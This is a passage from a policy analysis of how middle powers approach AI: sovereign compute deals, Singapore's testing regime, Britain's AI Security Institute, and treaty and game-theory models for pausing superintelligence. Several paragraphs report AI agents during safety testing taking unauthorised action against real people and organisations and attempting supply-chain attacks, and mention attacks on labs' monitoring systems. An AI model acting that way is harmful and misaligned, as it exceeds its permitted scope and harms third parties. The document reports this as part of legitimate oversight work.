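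Managed dependence is therefore a realistic way to get better prices and avoid reliance on one company, but it is much less convincing as a third way between the superpowers. Both countries have mostly chosen the American side and are bargaining over the terms. The Emirates have won more so far, but their privileges depend on a list that the Commerce Department can change, and G42's place on it expires in months. India's bargaining power may last longer because it comes from the size of its market and from an IT industry that could bring American AI to businesses around the world. Rhodium expects India to ask for reliable access to frontier models in return. A written guarantee of that access would protect India better than a second brand of American chip.

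### Rights and public money

Besides depending on foreigners, citizens depend on their own government to use AI fairly, and sovereign AI gives that government more power over them. Chatham House warns that such systems can automate surveillance and repression. The AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* describes the UAE's AI policy as a security regime and cites Human Rights Watch's concerns about mass surveillance.

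The UAE is a federation of monarchies whose citizens cannot vote out the officials who direct G42. The company's chairman also oversees national security. American export conditions protect the United States against chip diversion, but they don't make these officials accountable to citizens, and they exempt the Emirati armed forces and other government agencies from licensing. An agency could use its chips to monitor critics without violating any of the conditions.

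India has elections, independent courts and a parliament that can question ministers. These give Indians better means of holding a national AI programme to account and make abuses more likely to come to light. But they work only if people use them and can find out what the government has agreed to, and the supercomputer's price and ownership are still secret. India's data protection law also lets the government exempt its own agencies on broad grounds such as security and public order.

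India also has many more urgent uses for public money than the Emirates do. Its direct AI budget is modest, and a model that helps nurses or farmers in their own language could justify the expense. But the case for buying more chips is weak while most of the existing ones are idle. India would probably get more for the same money by training people in hospitals and local government to use AI, or by collecting good data in neglected languages.

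The concessions to foreign data centres may cost India more than the mission does. Indian states offer cheap land and power, partly in return for jobs that Rhodium thinks the industry cannot deliver. The states' finances are already strained, and data centres use water and electricity that homes and farms also need. India wasted 11% of its solar power in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid couldn't carry it. New data centres may therefore need costly power lines, as well as other sources of electricity at night. Rhodium expects local opposition to grow if communities bear these burdens while most of the computing serves customers abroad.

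## Singapore and the United Kingdom: testing and adopting models built abroad

India and the Emirates put much of their AI money into chips and data centres, while Singapore and the United Kingdom concentrate more on testing models built elsewhere and getting people to use them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, told AI safety researchers in May 2026 that her country "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She wants companies to choose Singapore because they can trust the AI there. Singapore and the United Kingdom also fund some AI development of their own.

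### Singapore's small models and its turn to business

AI Singapore, the national programme that adapted Apertus, also develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network). The model covers the region's languages and cultural references, and Singapore shares it with the other Southeast Asian states in ASEAN. Teo put its size at about 17 billion parameters in July (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at IBM Think on Tour Singapore*, 2026), a quarter of the size of the larger Apertus model.

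GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride* describes the 2026 update of Singapore's AI strategy as a pivot away from competing on computing power. Teo calls it a "double click" on the 2023 strategy rather than a reboot. Her description fits better, because SEA-LION was always too small to be an attempt to catch up with OpenAI, and the government still promotes it.

The update did change where the government puts its effort. Most people used computers and email at work before they used them at home, but they have often used AI at home first. Teo thinks individuals are becoming more productive faster than the firms that employ them. The government therefore plans to help 10,000 small and medium-sized firms use AI, as she announced in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*. It also plans to transform connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and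 finance, which together produce over 40% of GDP. Changi Airport, for example, is adding a terminal for about 50 million more passengers a year and will need an air traffic system that can handle more flights safely.

Much of this needs only ordinary AI. Teo met the two owners of a small food business who had used public training credits to learn how to write prompts. They then used a sales platform's AI assistant to work out which of their promotions paid off. They didn't need a national model, or even a very good one. Teo is also relaxed about where cheap models come from. In 2025 she called innovations such as China's DeepSeek "very welcome" because they bring down costs, Fortune (2025) reported.

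### How Singapore tests AI systems

In 2022, Singapore's government introduced AI Verify, a free software toolkit and checklist that companies use to test their own AI systems. The software measures, among other things, whether a system treats groups of people differently and whether small changes to the input change its answers significantly. To complete the checklist, a company provides evidence of how it manages risks. It then gets a report it can show to customers, though there is no pass mark.

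Customers may not trust a company's report on itself. In May, Teo announced a programme to accredit independent testers outside government, because firms that wanted a proper test kept asking whom they could trust to do one. Teo also told a United Nations meeting that Singapore is working with two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on a common method for testing generative AI. A common method would let a bank in Jakarta rely on a test done in Singapore. Even with accreditation, companies may favour lenient testers if they choose and pay their own, as sometimes happens with financial auditors.

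AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are harder to test. Teo points out that building codes, fire rules and aircraft checks guard against mistakes humans make, but that nobody yet knows whether agents make the same ones. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do and which systems it can reach, make specific people responsible for it, test and monitor it, and teach users what it can't do. For instance, a firm might let an agent draft a refund but require an employee to approve it.

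The government revised the framework after only four months, adding case studies from companies such as PwC and Workday. The government also tests its own agents in restricted settings with partners including Google. Frequent revision is sensible when so little is known. But the framework is voluntary, so a careless company can ignore it.

These tools mostly test a finished product, such as a bank's chatbot. They reveal much less about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. Testing for that takes specialists, a lot of computing power and access to the model without its safeguards, all of which Britain has, unlike most countries.

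### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In mid-2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Anthropic pays xAI about that much to rent one computing cluster for two days. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

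Developers choose to give AISI access to models before release. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In return, AISI's staff, who include former intelligence officials and researchers from leading laboratories, find weaknesses that companies would rather fix before criminals find them. AISI staff have also attacked the internal monitoring systems that frontier companies use to catch misbehaving models. Fudenberg and Koh recommend this kind of outside scrutiny.

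AISI can publish its findings, advise ministers and warn the public, but it cannot make a company submit a model, delay a release until the tests are finished, or fix the problems the tests find. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Even with good access, a test covers only one version of a model. AISI reported that, after testing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, it received a newer version that performed better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Results also depend on how much computing a test uses, since an agent that gets more time and more attempts can solve harder problems. A test that uses little computing may therefore make a model look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes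 AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Safety tests can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and later published a study of why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. A country that copies the British institute therefore needs secure facilities as well as skilled researchers.

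### The December 2026 test

AISI's hardest cyber test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it has no deliberate weak path for a model to find, and it follows many recommended security practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke in without human help every time they completed a run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures.

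| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. No model had completed AISI's easier simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the new network to hold out for much longer.

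The result doesn't mean that anyone with an OpenAI account can break into a well-run company. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, while OpenAI's public versions have them on. No defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The sample is also small, at twelve attempts. A model with a 78% success rate would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78% but could be below 100%. Its success rate on other networks could be quite different.

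OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it released the model. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. Britain therefore learned mainly whether to believe OpenAI's assessment and how quickly and cheaply an attack could succeed, and less about whether the model was dangerous.

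That knowledge was still useful because the NCSC, which had helped with the design, could tell British organisations at once that they needed to reassess their defences. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of frontier models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. Britain got this warning for a tiny fraction of what training a frontier model would cost, and training its own would have told it little about OpenAI's.

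### Does using AI matter more than building it?

A country can also get most of the economic benefit of AI from models that others have trained, if its firms and public services use them well. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, makes this case for Britain and Canada. It argues that manufacturers, hospitals and shipping companies can do what they need with a model close to the best available, as long as they build it into their daily work. It makes an exception for some military uses, where being milliseconds faster than an adversary could matter.

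*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best-known studies of workplace AI, supports the claim that a weaker model can be worth having. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced workers gained most, and the best workers gained little. The assistant ran on a model far less capable than those anyone can download for free today.

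Gains like these don't automatically spread to the whole economy. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official employment records. It found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but it found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours. A worker who finishes a report early may not use the extra time to produce more. The firm gains more if it reorganises the work, which is why Singapore now aims its programmes at employers as well as individuals.

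Both studies predate the agents of 2026, which can complete much longer tasks, so the effects are probably larger now. Neither compares countries that build models with countries that only use them. Singapore's high rate of AI use doesn't show that its firms have become more productive as a result.

The argument doesn't cover cyber-defence and the other uses for which Leicht wants the best model. But most of an economy consists of tasks such as scheduling, record-keeping and customer service. A country with a limited budget will usually do more good by spending its next million pounds on data and training for that work than on a national model.

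Adoption can also fail. RUSI's commentary admits that Britain and Canada have often struggled to turn good research into practical use. It proposes that they buy AI together, share standards and tests, jointly fund defence projects, try out military systems in war games, and make it easier for specialists to move between the two countries. The commentary describes adoption as a race too, and a government that measures success by how fast hospitals install AI could push them to skip checks. The commentary responds that people won't accept AI they consider unsafe, but patients can only reject AI over failures they notice, and slight misjudgments across thousands of cases could go unnoticed for years.

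### Testing and using AI by permission

AISI can test OpenAI's unreleased models only because OpenAI lets it, and a Singaporean hospital can use an American model only while the developer and Washington allow it. A month before the June cut-off, Teo listed this dependence among her four main worries about AI. She said countries may come to rely on systems they don't control and "cannot fully inspect", and may know little about how access is decided.

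A testing institute might soften its criticism of a developer to keep its access, which is a subtler danger than being cut off. The developer decides which version to hand over, when, and for how long. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released it a few days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Only OpenAI could switch off the safeguards. Britain's government is also taking on other obligations to the same companies. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, while the government invests £100 million.

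So far, AISI doesn't seem to have held back. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later, OpenAI gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra. This one case shows that a developer may put up with embarrassing results, but it can't show what would happen if AISI advised against a release worth billions of dollars.

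AISI needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models. AISI and its American counterpart found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. In another study, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Britain can use these gaps to estimate roughly when abilities it sees in a closed model will become available to everyone. But criminals can download an open model as soon as AISI can, and by then it is too late to ask the developer for changes.

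An article on ConservativeHome argues that independent testing should become an international norm rather than "a voluntary courtesy". Parliament could require such testing for any model sold in Britain, but a developer that disliked the terms could release its model elsewhere first and make British users wait. As a large buyer, the government could take the milder step of refusing to use a model in hospitals, tax offices or the armed forces until AISI had tested it and published the main results. The rule would be stronger if several countries adopted it, since a developer could give up Britain's public contracts more easily than those of Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan together.

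### Britain's own AI, and its role among middle powers

Britain hosts a frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, but doesn't control it. In 2025 the government promised up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI unit, which aims to keep more of the next generation of companies. According to Bennett School (2026), the public-policy school at Cambridge, the unit works like a venture capital firm, buying stakes in start-ups to help them grow. One of its investments is in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. The unit invests in fields where Britain already has an advantage instead of paying for a general-purpose model to rival Claude or GPT.

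The AI package of October 2026 follows a similar pattern. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises to spread the benefits of AI across the country, help British AI firms grow and protect the public. The listed sums total £621 million, according to EconoTimes, and two-thirds of that goes to four security programmes. In this package, then, Britain is spending far more on protection against AI than on building it.

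The government has also announced an AI taskforce modelled on the one that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that the taskforce should make Britain's continued access to AI valuable to both the American government and the leading developers, and prepare the country in case it loses that access anyway. AISI is one asset the taskforce could use, because both the developers and the American government benefit from its tests. But they could hire other testers, so AISI gives Britain less leverage than ASML gives the Netherlands.

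Britain might gain more by working with other middle powers. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) says a strategy based only on closeness to the United States "looks less sensible with every passing day". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help these countries cooperate. Bennett School (2025) suggested that Britain lead a coalition to write common AI standards and reserve a growing share of its public AI contracts for domestic firms. These two aims could conflict, since Canada and Germany have AI companies that would like those contracts.

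Testing is the most promising place to start, because AISI already has partners. It signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. An international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July. Countries that share results don't each need to build a Zero Energy. They would also find it harder to ignore a bad result that several institutes had confirmed.

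Singapore also brings countries together. It has written an AI guide for the 108-member Forum of Small States. In May it hosted more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including frontier developers and government testers. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports that they agreed on priorities for safety research. Singapore is a small state on good terms with both the United States and China, so it can invite people who might not come to a meeting in London.

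Britain has two handicaps as a leader. It is outside the EU and isn't among the seven countries behind Europe's new joint research laboratory, and its politics have been unstable. ECFR's *Middle powerhouse* (2026) notes that Andy Burnham, who took office in July, was the sixth person to become prime minister in ten years, and a partner might reasonably wonder whether his successor will keep the promises he makes. A change of prime minister is less likely to disrupt agreements between testing institutes than a prime minister's personal project. Meanwhile, Brookings observes that middle powers without a framework of their own tend to join the one Washington offers.

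Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek global rules that would prevent people from losing control of increasingly powerful AI. Britain can supply evidence for those rules from its own tests, but it would need both the United States and China to accept the rules.

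## Staying out and working for an international limit

Some people want global rules on AI to go further than testing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. A smaller country that shares this aim would stay out of the race and try to persuade everyone else to stop.

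### Why a smaller country might stay out

An AI that escaped human control would endanger people in Chile or Ireland as much as people in the country that built it, but the builder would get most of the benefit of building it first. A smaller country therefore bears the full risk of a race it has almost no chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues warn the United States that an AI race could let a rival overtake it, start a war, or lead to people losing control of the AI. A middle power would enter the race already behind, and it faces the dangers of war and loss of control whether or not it builds anything.

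A smaller country could also do more good by spending its money elsewhere. Leicht's proposed laboratory would cost $500 billion, while $500 million would cover the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute for more than five years. A government that trains its own frontier model would find it harder to ask others to stop, and its developers would probably lobby against a limit.

The argument for an international limit depends on the evidence that AI is dangerous, and experts disagree about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A government that thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to campaign for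 a ban, though it may still decide that racing is a waste of money.

A middle power that abstains alone gives up little, but it also achieves little, because the leaders would carry on as before. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in September 2026 that isolated, unverifiable and uneven pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Even a superpower can't do much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

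Smaller countries therefore matter more to an agreement than to the race. A country such as South Korea could offer to stay out on condition that others do too, which gives it bargaining power. It would lose that power if it promised in advance to stay out unconditionally.

### When rivals would agree to stop

Critics of a moratorium say that no state would join one, because any state that stopped would lose to a rival that carried on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when stopping would be in a state's own interest. In its model, two countries, a leader and a follower, each choose once between pausing and racing. A country that pauses works more slowly and takes full precautions, but it can still build superintelligence first. A country that races adds 0.15 to its capability, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing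 control of the superintelligence.

Four quantities decide the result. The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's advantage. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of a safe win, which the model sets at 1. Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what it takes to build superintelligence, and a high σ gives the weaker country more chance of getting there first. If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

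P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

| Outcome | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe so much that racing isn't worth it |
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing to the rival more than a catastrophe, especially if they are nearly level |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause if it were sure that the other would |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is well ahead and the cost of a catastrophe is moderate |

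In subversion, the least obvious of these, the follower races while the leader pauses. Suppose Δ is 0.2, σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good (C = 2). If both pause, the follower has a 12% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.12. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance rises to 38% and its expected payoff to 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.21, so it races. The leader still pauses because it is likely to win anyway, which makes extra speed worth less to it than safety. Against a racing follower, its expected payoff is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races.

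The follower joins the pause only if C is at least

(W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1.

In this example, that value is 3.6. It falls to 2.2 if W is 0.7, because losing is then less painful, and to 1.6 if σ is 0.2. If the lead is only 0.1, both countries race when C is below 2.8 and both pause when it is above 4.3. Between those values, the result depends on whether they trust each other.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly take the harm from losing control seriously. They cite public statements by researchers, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but it can't establish that American or Chinese leaders consider a catastrophe three or four times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues concede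 that the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited.

### What a third country changes

The model has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more. The same formula can cover a third country if each country's odds of winning depend on its capability and speed as before. With Δ, σ and W as in the example, these are the values of C at which the follower would join a paused leader.

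| Position of the third country | If it pauses | If it races |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind (0.5 behind the leader) | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Level with the follower (0.2 behind the leader) | 3.6 | 5.2 |

If C is 4, a pause between the two big countries would survive if a third country far behind them decided to race, but it would collapse if that country were as capable as the follower. A national programme like Switzerland's does not threaten such an agreement, but a successful version of Leicht's laboratory could.

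A distant country may be harder to persuade than the follower, because it has less to lose. If the winner takes everything, it would stay out only if C were at least 4.1. But at C = 2, racing would gain it less than 1% of the value of a win. The model leaves out the cost of chips and staff, and any realistic figure for these would outweigh that gain. If the country expected an ally to share most of the benefits (W = 0.3), it would stay out at any C above 0.5.

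A country can also affect the result without building anything. At C = 2, the follower gains only 0.09 by racing, or 9% of the value of a safe win, so a penalty of that size would persuade it to pause. Sanctions by chip suppliers might be enough if the prize were an ordinary commercial lead, but almost certainly not if the follower expected to dominate the world.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

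*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide limit on training. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have since drafted a full agreement. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴, and smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could use up to 10²³ calculations to train an existing model further.

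These limits would end most of the national programmes that middle powers are paying for. Switzerland's larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, nearly seven times the maximum for a new model. Switzerland could keep using it but couldn't train another like it. Even the update to version 1.5 would have broken the limit on further training, since it took roughly 8 × 10²³ calculations by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. In South Korea's contest, a team with 1,000 B200 chips would reach the maximum for a new model in about 13 days.

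Each country would also have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into sites open to inspection. This rule would cover any group more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country would update its list of these chips every 90 days and ask permission before moving any. It would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and inspectors could interview its scientists.

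In return, a member could keep running today's models and buying chips for permitted uses, and could seek exemptions for work such as medical technology. Non-members would get no AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

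Smaller members would have little say. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. The council could invite others to its debates without a vote. Scher and colleagues expect that states with particular leverage over AI might later join the council. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make a seat a condition of signing. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

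Scher and colleagues admit that neither superpower has the political will for this. They suggest starting with transparency and other measures that build confidence.

### A coalition of middle powers

Some advocates of a limit propose that middle powers form a coalition to put pressure on the United States and China rather than wait for them to act. The coalition's agreement would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. They would respond to each further step towards superintelligence with penalties agreed in advance, up to complete economic isolation. Acting together would mean that no country faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members would claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, either superpower could badly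 weaken the other by joining, and the advocates hope this would eventually lead both to join.

The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over 20% of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would need India or many poorer countries, and India has just joined an American-led declaration on AI supply chains.

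The plan also depends on acting early, because a superpower that expected superintelligence within a few years might accept enormous losses to get it. The United States could threaten to withdraw military protection from individual members of the coalition, as Leicht fears it would do to the backers of a joint laboratory. If the coalition stopped buying American AI, its own hospitals and firms would also face the kind of cut-off that Washington imposed in June 2026.

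### Why verification gets harder with time

The parties to any agreement have to detect cheating while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that this time shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries. But the world keeps adding chips during the pause (Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months), so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster.

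Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it. If it is caught in time, its rival resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0. A country therefore gains by cheating only if its chance of success is above (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. If monitoring would detect cheating m times a month on average, and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of success is e^(−mw), so monitoring deters cheating if m is at least 0.383/w.

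Monitoring also costs money. Each country is better off by 1.5 under the agreement than in a race, and at the cost Gan assumes, that gain covers an m of at most 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

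The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

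The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the much higher risks in his underlying scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. His standard of deterrence is also modest, because cheating would still succeed about two times in three at the minimum level of monitoring. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, and smaller countries could act on it by developing cheaper inspection methods and supplying inspectors. The chip-making countries could also slow the growth in computing power, which ends the period when the agreement can hold.

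Better algorithms also make a fixed limit on computing less effective over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today would fit under the draft treaty's limit in about two years, and at the fastest in under seven months. Barnett, who helped to write the draft, therefore thinks that a long pause must restrict research as well as chips.

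Barnett also warns that a limit becomes harder to enforce as chips spread to more places, especially military sites that governments won't open to inspectors. Sovereign AI programmes add to this spread, even if they never come near the frontier. A country that wants to keep the option of a treaty open could register its chips now and put them in a few large data centres. It should be even more careful about releasing powerful open-weight models because, as Barnett notes, a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

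### Objections and replies

Sceptics doubt that smaller countries have enough leverage to bring about a limit. Withholding lithography machines or memory chips works slowly, and a country can't easily use the same leverage for two purposes. If the Netherlands promises Washington a reliable supply of lithography machines in return for access to AI models, it can't also threaten to withhold the machines until Washington accepts a treaty.

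Influence doesn't always require a threat. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began the diplomatic effort at the UN that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Small states can draft rules, host talks and offer inspectors whom both sides trust. But the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT too, and no small state could have imposed it on them.

Free-riding is a more serious problem. A country gets most of the safety from a limit without joining, and it could use the others' pause to catch up. The draft mainly addresses this by denying outsiders chips, which works as long as a few factories make nearly all of them. Governments may also free-ride on diplomacy, with each waiting for another to antagonize the United States first. The middle-power agreement deals with this well by taking effect only above a certain size, so early signatories would give up little until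 enough others had joined.

Most middle powers sell no frontier models and would lose little revenue from a ban on building better ones, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose chip-related sales. Existing models would remain available, but everyone would have to wait longer for medical and scientific advances that need more capable AI.

Forethought worries about a much larger loss, because the United States might produce as much as 99% of the world's output if superintelligence arrives anyway. It therefore advises middle powers to help the United States beat China and bargain for a good position in return. A country that used its leverage to seek a treaty that failed could end up with neither a limit on AI nor a deal with the United States. But Forethought's strategy doesn't protect a country if the winner loses control of its AI, so a government's choice depends largely on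 how likely it thinks that is.

The hardest objection to answer is that a limit would freeze the leaders' advantage. The United States and China would keep the best existing models, most of the chips and the vetoes, while countries that never had a chance to catch up would promise not to try. The NPT is similarly unequal in letting five countries keep nuclear weapons, and it still has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Four such exceptions would probably be too many for an AI treaty if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

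Supporters can reply that the draft would also stop the leaders, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep what they had. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) instead compares the agreement to a defensive alliance of former enemies against a common threat. Powerful states have also agreed to limit themselves before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. Unequal rules may also be better for a small country than an unlimited race, which would probably leave it even further behind the leaders.

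Smaller countries would still need guarantees about what happens when the limit ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals should agree to share power before anyone knows who will win, because most states would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power to a 20% chance of all of it. Afterwards, the winner would have no reason to agree. This gives the United States and China a reason to make a deal, but a country that everyone expects to lose has to offer something else, such as chips, inspectors or its signature.

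A promise made in time might not last either. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the penalties for breaking a promise may look large today but seem trivial to a much more powerful America, and that future leaders may have different goals. Inspections and shared control over chips would therefore protect small states better than a written assurance.

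### What governments had done by December 2026

The UN has moved towards common rules, but not a moratorium. In June 2026 its scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, but GDN Online reported that they did not intend it to produce a treaty. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017.

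Smaller countries led the next steps. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common minimum standards for frontier systems and shared ways to verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. The Paris Call, which a smaller group of countries and companies signed that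 month, sets no common limit on risk.

Many of the countries at Bridgetown also want more AI of their own. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants asked for both shared regional pools of chips and human control of frontier models. These aims are compatible if the pools are small and open to inspection, but a treaty as strict as MIRI's would severely limit countries' ability to build models on their own terms. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, almost a year after he leaves office.

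## Commitments on military AI

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict large training runs, but software that steers a drone towards a tank needs far less computing power. A country could therefore accept the strictest limit on superintelligence and still have to decide how much AI to put in its weapons.

### Why it is harder to stay out

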